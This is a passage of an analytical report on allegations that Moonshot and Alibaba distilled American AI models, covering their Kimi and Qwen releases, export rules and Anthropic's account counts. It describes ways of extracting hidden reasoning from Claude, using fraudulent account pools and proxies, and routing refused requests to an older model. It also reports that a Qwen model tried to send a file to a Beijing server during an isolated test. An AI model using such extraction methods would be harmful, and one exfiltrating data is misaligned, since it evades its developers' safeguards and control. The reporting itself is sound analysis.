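Moonshot has always depended on outside investors, whereas DeepSeek was funded by its founder's hedge fund until 2026. One of Moonshot's backers is Alibaba, which the advisory also names (SiliconANGLE, *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3*, 2026). Alibaba reported paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024, a share that later rounds have probably diluted. The investment is not evidence of a joint distillation campaign. Anthropic attributes separate traffic to each company, and the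 only other labs it mentions finding in Alibaba's pools of accounts are DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Moonshot raised $500 million around the start of 2026, which brought its cash to $1.4 billion, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* (2026). The round reportedly valued the company at $4.3 billion, but that figure is probably well out of date since the success of its K3 model in July. The money was meant to let Moonshot develop K3 without rushing to go public. By October, though, the company was planning to list its shares, and its executives were trying to settle a dispute with a shareholder first, according to a Mint report linked in ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

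Moonshot earns money from subscriptions to the assistant, from a coding program called Kimi Code, from business accounts and from its API. Many customers are outside China. Fortune (2026) reported at K3's launch that businesses around the world were questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that American companies were increasingly choosing cheaper models like Kimi. Some of these companies build on Kimi. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers launching products based on Chinese open models. Moonshot doesn't collect all the revenue from Kimi's use, because other companies can download an open-weight model and sell access to it.

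### The models from K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and designed it for agentic work and programming. Like DeepSeek's V3, K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. In November, Moonshot released K2 Thinking, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Several more versions of K2 came out in the first half of 2026.

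| Model | Release | Parameters | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | agentic tasks and coding |
| K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | long reasoning combined with tools |
| K3 | 16 July 2026, weights on 27 July | 2.8 trillion | long coding projects, office work and reasoning |
| K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026, weights on 4 November | about 3 trillion | coding, 3D modelling and financial research |

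A rumour spread that Moonshot had trained K2 Thinking for $4.6 million, much like the rumour about the cost of DeepSeek's V3. Yang rejected the number in a question-and-answer session on Reddit (Zhang, 2025). "That number isn't official," he wrote, adding that no single figure could cover exploration and failed experiments as well as the final run. The agencies make a similar complaint about DeepSeek's published figure but do not challenge any figure for Moonshot.

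K3 was the largest open-weight model when it came out. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 896 experts that uses 16 at a time. It has two new components. Kimi Delta Attention keeps track of long texts with less computation, which helps K3 handle up to a million tokens at once. Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of particular earlier layers, whereas in most language models a layer receives a running total of all the earlier outputs. Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into performance.

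The company conceded that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In the company's results table, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 59.0 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. K3 beat Fable 5 by 88.3 to 84.6 on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but lost by 43.5 to 53.3 on HLE, a very hard general exam, when neither used tools. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early scores might exaggerate how reliably the model did real work.

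Moonshot tightened its licence between K2 and K3 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K2 came with a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive standard licence. Companies could use the model freely, but any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through the routing service OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

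K3.1 Pro uses much the same base model as K3. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the main difference is post-training, where Moonshot used substantially more computing for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro "3T-class", which appears to be K3's 2.8 trillion parameters rounded up. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had published the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. K3.1 Pro became one of the strongest open-weight models, though the best closed American models remain ahead of it.

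Moonshot also deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. It cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Maier notes that the launch announcement, unusually for its kind, explains how the company tested and then lowered the model's skill at writing working exploits.

### What the agencies allege

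The agencies accuse Moonshot of "a widespread distillation campaign" since at least mid-2025. They write that the company took GPT-4o data to train K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train K3. It allegedly sought help with SFT, RL, software engineering and mathematics. The agencies list eighteen American models:

- from Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking and Claude Fable 5
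- from OpenAI: GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-oss-20b, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex and GPT-5 Pro
- from Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nano Banana
- from xAI: Grok Code Fast-1

The agencies counted eighteen models, but two are duplicates, which leaves sixteen. Nano Banana is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched on. CyberScoop repeated the figure of eighteen.

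GPT-oss-20b does not belong in a list of restricted models. OpenAI published its weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software and does not forbid training another model on its answers. Moonshot could run the model on its own computers without opening an account or sending requests to OpenAI. Distilling it would be the kind of legitimate practice that the agencies say they accept.

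The mention of GPT-3 is puzzling because OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, a year and a half before the agencies' starting date. The agencies may mean the later GPT-3.5, but that was far behind K2 by the summer of 2025, and it is hard to see what Moonshot would have wanted from it. The image models also fit poorly with the listed skills, since their output cannot teach Kimi mathematics. They could have supplied examples for training Kimi to understand images, but the agencies do not mention that skill in Moonshot's case.

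The duplicates and the open-weight model may come from the way the list was compiled. Resellers and the software that passes requests between models often list one model several times, under a nickname, an official name and a separate label for its reasoning mode. The agencies may have copied names from such a menu or from a configuration file, though this is a guess because they don't describe their source. If they did, the list shows which models Moonshot could call, which is weaker evidence than a record of which answers it trained on.

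The release dates are consistent with the claim about GPT-4o and K2. GPT-4o had been available for fourteen months when K2 came out, and both models answer without a long chain of thought, so Moonshot could have used GPT-4o's replies as examples for SFT. But a campaign that began in mid-2025 would have had only weeks to affect the original K2. If the claim is true, either Moonshot started earlier, which the words "at least" allow, or the data went into later versions of K2.

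Apart from Fable 5, every model on the list was available by early October 2025. The list includes none of the Claude Opus models that Anthropic released between then and June 2026, although K3 was in development during those months and Anthropic reports that Moonshot's requests in the spring and summer of 2026 went mostly to Opus. The agencies seem to have had detailed information about Moonshot's activity in 2025 and a separate piece of information about Fable 5.

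### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

That information had been public, at least as an accusation, since 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, when the White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Kratsios wrote that the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale. CyberScoop later dated the accusation to June, before K3's release.

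Other officials joined in at once. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose conduct amounted to theft. Axios reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, made a similar claim. Lawfare interpreted the posts as a coordinated signal that the government meant to act against Chinese AI companies.

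None of these officials published logs, account records or examples of copied answers. On the day of the accusation, OpenAI was more cautious than the White House. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that a number of AI experts publicly rejected the accusation. They called it "political" and "reckless", complained that officials had not justified it, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Some also pointed to K3's technical innovations. The copyright argument is a reasonable answer to Helberg's talk of stolen intellectual property, but Moonshot could have broken Anthropic's terms without infringing anyone's copyright. The innovations are evidence of the company's skill, but they do less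 to show its innocence. Nobody could have copied Kimi Delta Attention from Claude's answers, which do not reveal how Claude is built, but a company can design its own model and still train it on another model's answers.

Support for the accusation came mostly from the American government and Moonshot's competitors. Anthropic also says that in its own experiments, distillation greatly improved a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. If that is right, a fairly short period of access could have been valuable.

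The best-known reply from Moonshot's side was a sarcastic X post by an employee, Randy Xian, the day after the accusation: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." He counted from 1 July, when he said Fable 5 "went public", to 15 July, the date he gave for K3's launch.

His starting date is wrong, or at least incomplete. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government, concerned about a way around the model's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) dates the suspension from 12 June to 1 July, and Schenck's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy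 tale* (2026) confirms that the model then returned worldwide.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days on which Fable 5 had been available |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches it off | about 3 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores it | about 3 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 | about 18 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | about 29 |

Moonshot therefore had about 18 days of possible access over a 37-day period before K3's launch. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its preview version, so Moonshot probably did not get the same abilities earlier from Mythos, the more restricted model of the same class.

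Moonshot can't have used Fable 5 in K3's pretraining, because it had to settle the design of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and begin feeding it trillions of tokens long before June. The company also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code "in the late stages" of development, so a usable model existed some time before the launch. Xian's joke is a fair answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5.

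The interval does leave enough time for post-training. Anthropic's later count works out to about 250,000 Moonshot exchanges a day across all Claude models. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, in just over three days. Supervised fine-tuning also takes little compute compared with pretraining. All of the post-training for DeepSeek's V3 took 5,000 GPU hours, or about two and a half hours on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used.

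Fitting the new examples into the training schedule is harder. Developers usually put SFT near the start of post-training and follow it with RL, which is slow for an agentic model because each attempt at a task can take hours. If Moonshot had added Fable 5's answers at the SFT stage, it would have had to repeat some of the RL that followed. It could have done this with answers collected between 9 and 12 June, more than a month before the launch. Answers collected in July would have been more useful in a short final round of SFT. Moonshot could also have used Fable 5 to write or grade tasks during RL without changing the earlier stages.

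Moonshot's announcement shows that somebody was running Fable 5 for comparison before 16 July. Its notes describe tests of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, including one on Moonshot's internal coding benchmark. For another comparison, Moonshot writes that a third party had evaluated Fable 5. Anthropic bans commercial use in China, which raises the question of whose account the tests used. But companies normally test their rivals' models, and a few thousand test answers would not amount to a distillation campaign.

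According to the same notes, when Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy, the software automatically passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Some of what a distiller collected as Fable 5 output could therefore have come from the older model, particularly on cybersecurity, where Fable 5's safeguards are strictest. In the week of the accusation, British and American government testers found K3's hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models. That could mean that K3 learned little from Fable 5, or only that Fable 5's answers contained little about hacking.

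Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the accusation. In its September report, it described the campaigns it had detected as aimed at its Opus-class models and wrote that only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It describes attempts on Fable 5 in its account of Z.AI but does not mention the model in its account of Moonshot. Anthropic holds the logs for Fable 5 and had good reason to publicise a successful campaign against its best public model. It may have given the government evidence that it did not publish, or the agencies may have other sources.

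The agencies use "significant" to describe the data that Moonshot extracted, and the advisory does not measure the data's effect on K3. The dates make a late contribution from Fable 5 possible, but the only public evidence for it is the government's claim. The evidence that Moonshot had a system for distilling Claude in general is much stronger.

### The American companies' accounts

Anthropic's first count, in February 2026, was over 3.4 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of several types, which made it harder to recognise the requests as one operation. The requests covered agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and building agents that operate a computer by themselves. The last two would help to explain the image models in the advisory. Anthropic identified Moonshot by comparing request metadata with the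 public profiles of its senior staff. Later in the campaign, Moonshot allegedly turned to extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning.

The September count, which covered May to July 2026, was over 23 million, nearly seven times the earlier count. Anthropic gave no dates for the earlier count, so the growth in daily traffic is unknown. Better detection may also explain part of the increase.

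Anthropic says that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, secretly sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, less than many ordinary users send, so a provider that looked at one account at a time would have had little reason to suspect anything.

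The relayed requests in that period make up only about 1% of the 23 million. The rest must have come from relaying at other times or from requests that Moonshot produced itself, and Anthropic does not say how many came from each. Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges for training. To recover the full reasoning behind Claude's replies, it used the same method with "thinking signatures" that Anthropic describes in DeepSeek's case.

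As with DeepSeek, the practice exposed customers' data to a foreign company. One user, whom Anthropic believes is connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked Kimi whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Another user, an engineer working on an internal system for a large state-owned enterprise, revealed valid passwords from several major Chinese companies. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that an outside company would see their requests. If the account is true, it should worry Moonshot's paying customers more than the dispute over Fable 5, because they did not get the product they chose and lost control of their data.

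On 30 September, OpenAI dropped its earlier caution and accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. This does not establish that they succeeded, but Anthropic had already reported the same goal.

A month later, The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, including Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) carries Reuters' summary of the story. The claim fits Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro, in which most of the new work was in post-training, where another model's outputs are most useful. Unlike the official accusations,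 it comes from people who could say what Moonshot did with the outputs, which an American provider cannot see from its logs. But these people are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their account from the story.

### The turn to Google and Meta

In late November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic models had become harder to copy. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a person familiar with Moonshot, who said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had slowed the company's work and that the latest Google and Meta models were good enough to be attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. *Moonshot AI Reportedly Uses Google and Meta Outputs* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives a similar account.

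Anthropic says it can require suspicious users to prove their identity, and that it tries to trace groups of fraudulent accounts to the organisation behind them instead of closing the accounts one by one. With Fable 5.1, it also began preventing new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's encrypted reasoning. Such changes had been a common way to make Claude reveal the reasoning. The restriction appears to be aimed at the kind of method Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used.

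The report about Google does not quite fit the advisory. The agencies had already listed three Gemini models, one of them twice, among Moonshot's sources in 2025. Moonshot may have stopped using Gemini when Claude and GPT were clearly better, then gone back to it. Or its earlier use may have been small, in which case the agencies' long list makes the campaign look broader than it was. The agencies do not mention Meta in their account of Moonshot.

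The move would also be evidence that Moonshot values distillation highly, since a company that could easily do without American outputs would have little reason to look for a second-best supplier. But the safeguards reportedly slowed Moonshot's work without stopping it, so its progress cannot depend on those outputs alone.

### Rented chips and the rule of 19 November

Moonshot's second supply problem is that it trains its models on computing power rented from data centres outside China. American export controls had long restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Moonshot and other Chinese companies could still use these chips remotely if someone else owned them and kept them in another country.

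The Commerce Department's new rule restricts this arrangement. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has needed a US licence to provide a Chinese AI company with more than a set amount of computing power. The data centre's owner is legally responsible for complying, and may have other American chips at stake. The threshold exempts small customers but covers the largest training runs, which a company like Moonshot needs for a new flagship model.

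According to Reuters' sources, Moonshot has responded by trying harder to rent capacity in Europe, and it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Europe is at best a partial solution, because data centres there also count as being abroad. Renting there would help if the operator obtained a licence or if Moonshot stayed below the limit. The rule would not apply if Moonshot used Chinese chips, but moving a large training run to different hardware takes time. Moonshot has done some preparation. For K3's launch, it tested the model's ability to write efficient code for both Nvidia's H200 and a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor", and it chose number formats for K3 that many kinds of hardware can handle.

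Z.AI, whose GLM-5.5 is also late, is less exposed because it has begun to run its own data centre on Chinese chips. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about the middle of 2027. This is a worst-case estimate. Moonshot has worked at that pace before, releasing K3 a year after K2, with smaller updates in between.

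The rule and the safeguards also make each other more effective. Distilled answers can save a developer some of the research and trial and error behind a good model, but the developer still has to train its own model, and K3.1 Pro improved mainly because Moonshot used more computing power for RL. With fewer chips, Moonshot would have more reason to want examples from American models, just as those examples are becoming harder to get.

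## Alibaba and its Qwen models

Alibaba is a Chinese internet group that Jack Ma and a group of partners founded in Hangzhou in 1999. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It owns Taobao and Tmall, two of China's largest shopping sites, along with delivery and travel services. It also rents out computing power through its cloud business, the largest in China, which is the main way it sells access to its Qwen family of AI models.

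In the year to March 2025, Alibaba had revenue of about 996 billion yuan ($137 billion), including about 118 billion from cloud computing. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have little left if their models failed, but Alibaba would still have its online shopping business. It also has far more money to spend, and in February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in equipment for cloud computing and AI over three years. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models to save on computing and research. That motive is weaker for a company of Alibaba's size, though saving time could matter to it just as much.

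Alibaba has stakes in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI, three of its competitors on the agencies' list. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic alleges that Alibaba shared distilled data with them.

### The Qwen team and its products

Alibaba's AI research group, Tongyi Lab, develops Qwen. Lin Junyang, the technical lead, left in March 2026 after Alibaba made Qwen a priority for the whole group and reassigned responsibilities within the team, according to a source quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Sources*. Alibaba denied online rumours that the core team had resigned together and that the company was retreating from open-source releases.

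Consumers use Qwen through the Qwen chatbot app, which Alibaba relaunched in November 2025 and then connected to its shopping, food delivery and travel services. Businesses and developers pay for the models by the token through an API called QwenCloud. Alibaba also builds Qwen into an office assistant and a coding program called Qoder. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* lists both among the products that offer the newest model. Alibaba can therefore make money from a model without charging for the chatbot.

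### The models from Qwen-7B to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba has released hundreds of models since 2023, many of them small enough to run on a laptop. It uses the name "Max" for the most powerful version of a generation.

| Model | Release | Weights | Size or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | August 2023 | open | 7 billion parameters, the first open-weight Qwen |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | closed | general flagship |
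| Qwen3 | April 2025 | open | eight models, the largest with 235 billion parameters |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | open | 480 billion parameters, for programming |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | closed | over 1 trillion parameters |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | open | 397 billion parameters in the first model |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | open | 2.4 trillion parameters |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | closed | 2.4 trillion parameters |

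Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Max as a match for the best American models. In the company's own tests, it scored about as well as Claude Fable 5, ahead on some coding and engineering tasks and behind on some tests of general reasoning. *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reports that the model became the top Chinese model for text on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, though several of Anthropic's models ranked higher. Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong after the launch.

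Qwen4-Max has as many parameters as its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba redesigned three parts of the model, whereas Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of Qwen3.5. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. The new model used 24% to 35% fewer tokens, which alone would have reduced the cost to roughly $2.90 to $3.40, and lower prices would account for the rest.

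Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) points out that the company's published results are more mixed. Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the sixteen tests for which Alibaba published results. On the software engineering test DeepSWE, it scored 75.7 against 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

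### Open weights and closed flagships

Developers have built on Qwen more than on almost any other model family. By September 2025, Alibaba counted over 600 million downloads and more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen. The download count overstates how many people use the models, because automated systems often download the same files many times. The number of derived models is better evidence of reuse, although many of them are minor variations.

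Some of Qwen's users are large American companies. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. Other Chinese laboratories also use Qwen. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released four Qwen models that it had trained on R1's answers. This was distillation with Qwen as the student, and Alibaba's licence allowed it.

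Because Qwen is easy to reuse, people have also suspected developers of using it without saying so. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper that prompted claims that Huawei had copied parts of a Qwen model for its Pangu Pro. Huawei's AI lab denied this and said it had developed and trained the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

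A model with open weights can still be unsafe to run. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere sells competing models, but anyone can download the Qwen model and try to reproduce the result.

Alibaba has promised to publish only the small and medium-sized models of the Qwen4 generation, which leaves out Qwen4-Max. Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights, and Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed. The company has therefore gone back to its usual practice, although Stan contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships.

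Alibaba did not explain the decision in its launch announcement. The most likely reason is commercial, because any cloud company can run an open-weight model and undercut the developer's price. Small open models cost Alibaba less in lost sales, and they attract developers who may later pay for the flagship. Safety may have been another reason. Alibaba says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Closed weights make it harder for users to undo such training.

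### What the agencies allege

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Alibaba's conduct in one sentence, under the heading "Other companies". They write that in late 2025 it distilled "Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5". They allege that the company wanted to improve its models in software engineering, customer service dialogue and "image/character creation", and to combine reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation. In their summary, they add that Alibaba distilled the models on an industrial scale for its Qwen family.

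The Alibaba entry is much less detailed than those for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agencies list twelve American models for DeepSeek and eighteen for Moonshot, and connect the data with particular Chinese models. In Alibaba's entry they do not name any Qwen model, and the American names they give are vague. Claude 4 is a generation of models, while Opus and Sonnet are product lines that run through several generations. At least five models on sale in late 2025 fit these names: Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each fit two of the names.

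The charge against Alibaba is too general to contain impossible dates like those that weaken the charge against DeepSeek. All the American models were available by the end of November 2025. If Alibaba used their answers, the first major release that could have benefited much was Qwen3.5, in February 2026, since Qwen3-Max came out too early.

Alibaba already had a strong coding model by then. In July 2025 it said that Qwen3-Coder performed about as well as the Claude 4 models on SWE-bench, a software repair test (Chen, 2025, *China's Alibaba Releases Open-Source AI Coding Model That Rivals Claude 4*). The campaign the agencies describe therefore cannot explain how Qwen first reached that level. Earlier distillation remains possible, since the first Claude 4 models had been on sale for two months.

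Customer service is an obvious interest for a company with millions of merchants on its shopping sites. Image creation is harder to explain, because Claude writes text and code but does not generate photographs or paintings. Alibaba could have asked it for descriptions to use with a separate image model. "Character creation" may also mean inventing personalities for chatbots, which a language model can do well. The last item, the integration of RL, SFT and distillation, refers to training methods and could mean that Alibaba's engineers asked Claude for help building their training system, which Anthropic later reported in more detail.

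### Anthropic's letter of June 2026

Anthropic accused Alibaba three months before the agencies did. In a letter dated 10 June 2026, it told Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee, about "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The committee was about to hold a hearing on AI. Anthropic also informed White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. News organisations made the letter public two weeks later.

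Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges, about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The operators mainly targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April, about a week before this period began, so the operators may have started in order to copy it.

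Anthropic also warned that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It has reported no attempts to distill Mythos Preview itself, so the warning is a prediction about the effect of copying weaker models.

The letter gave new support to an existing bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told Fortune (2026) that Alibaba was exploiting the kind of gap in export controls that the bill was meant to close. The bill mainly concerns controlled technology, such as advanced chips, that foreign companies use through the cloud. It's not clear that buying a model's answers would count as using controlled technology, so the bill might do more to limit Alibaba's training of models abroad than its access to Claude.

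### The September count

In September, Anthropic raised the total to over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and called the campaign the largest it had measured. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba allegedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which few people could send by hand but a program easily could.

The two counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they cannot be added together. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell within the overlap, the other 122 million would have taken place in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, raising the daily average from 640,000 to about 2.2 million. But Anthropic may have attributed some of the spring traffic to Alibaba only after it wrote to the senators. The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from growth in the campaign and how much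 from better detection.

Alibaba's method was simpler than the replay of "thinking signatures" that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its software added a fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text markers before giving the final answer. For the question about the draining tank, Claude would write the two steps of arithmetic between the markers and then give "12 minutes". Another program could then turn the text into a supervised fine-tuning example, with the reasoning and the answer already separated.

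Anthropic says the transcripts came from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The Qwen 3.5 claim is hard to reconcile with the release dates. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and the first Qwen3.5 model on 16 February, so Alibaba had eleven days to collect answers and train on them. The exchanges Anthropic counted came months later. Smaller Qwen3.5 models followed in the next few weeks, and Anthropic may mean those or an earlier stage of the campaign. Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 fit the dates better because they came later. Anthropic does not mention Qwen3.8-Max, although Alibaba released it just after the period of the count, when answers from June and July would have been most useful.

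The transcripts would have been a large set of post-training examples. If Claude wrote 1,000 tokens per exchange, a rough guess, its output would total about 150 billion tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 240 times as many, so the transcripts could not have replaced Alibaba's own pretraining.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models, create reinforcement learning environments and research model architecture. This engineering work broke Anthropic's ban on use by Chinese companies, but it does not quite fit the usual meaning of distillation because it did not require training Qwen on Claude's answers.

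The agencies and Anthropic describe different events. The agencies refer to late 2025, before Opus 4.6 or 4.7 existed, and say nothing specific about the much larger campaign of 2026. Anthropic did not name Alibaba when it made its first accusations in February 2026, so either the evidence for 2025 came from another source or Anthropic found it later. Anthropic's account makes the earlier charge more plausible because it describes similar conduct by the same company, but it does not independently confirm what happened in 2025.

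### Who counts as Alibaba

Anthropic attributes the campaign to operators "affiliated with Alibaba", and the heading of its September account adds Qwen and Tongyi Lab. "Affiliated" covers Alibaba's own researchers, and it could also cover contractors who collect data for them or staff in other parts of the group. Anthropic does not define the term more narrowly.

Alibaba's cloud business also makes attribution harder, because many unrelated companies rent its servers, and requests from those servers carry Alibaba's network addresses. If Anthropic had relied on these addresses alone, it could have counted cloud customers as Alibaba. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of the total, because the accounts used residential proxies, which hide the original address by passing traffic through home internet connections. Anthropic also describes what happened to the transcripts after Alibaba collected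 them, which suggests that it had evidence from the contents of the requests.

The shared accounts are a more serious source of possible error in the 151 million figure, which Anthropic describes as traffic "attributable to" Alibaba. Alibaba allegedly used two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could have separated Alibaba's requests by their fixed instruction, but it does not say whether it did so or how it counted requests that lacked the instruction.

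Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude, but it does not accuse Alibaba of this. By its account, the traffic did not come from people who used the Qwen app or paid for Qwen through the cloud.

### Alibaba's response

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter, and the state-run newspaper Global Times had received no reply from the company when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Alibaba also did not comment on the advisory in September, according to The Next Web. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because a listed company that is suing the US government has good legal reasons to say little.

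Global Times instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors. He also defended distillation as common practice, and China's Ministry of Commerce did the same in September. That month, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude.

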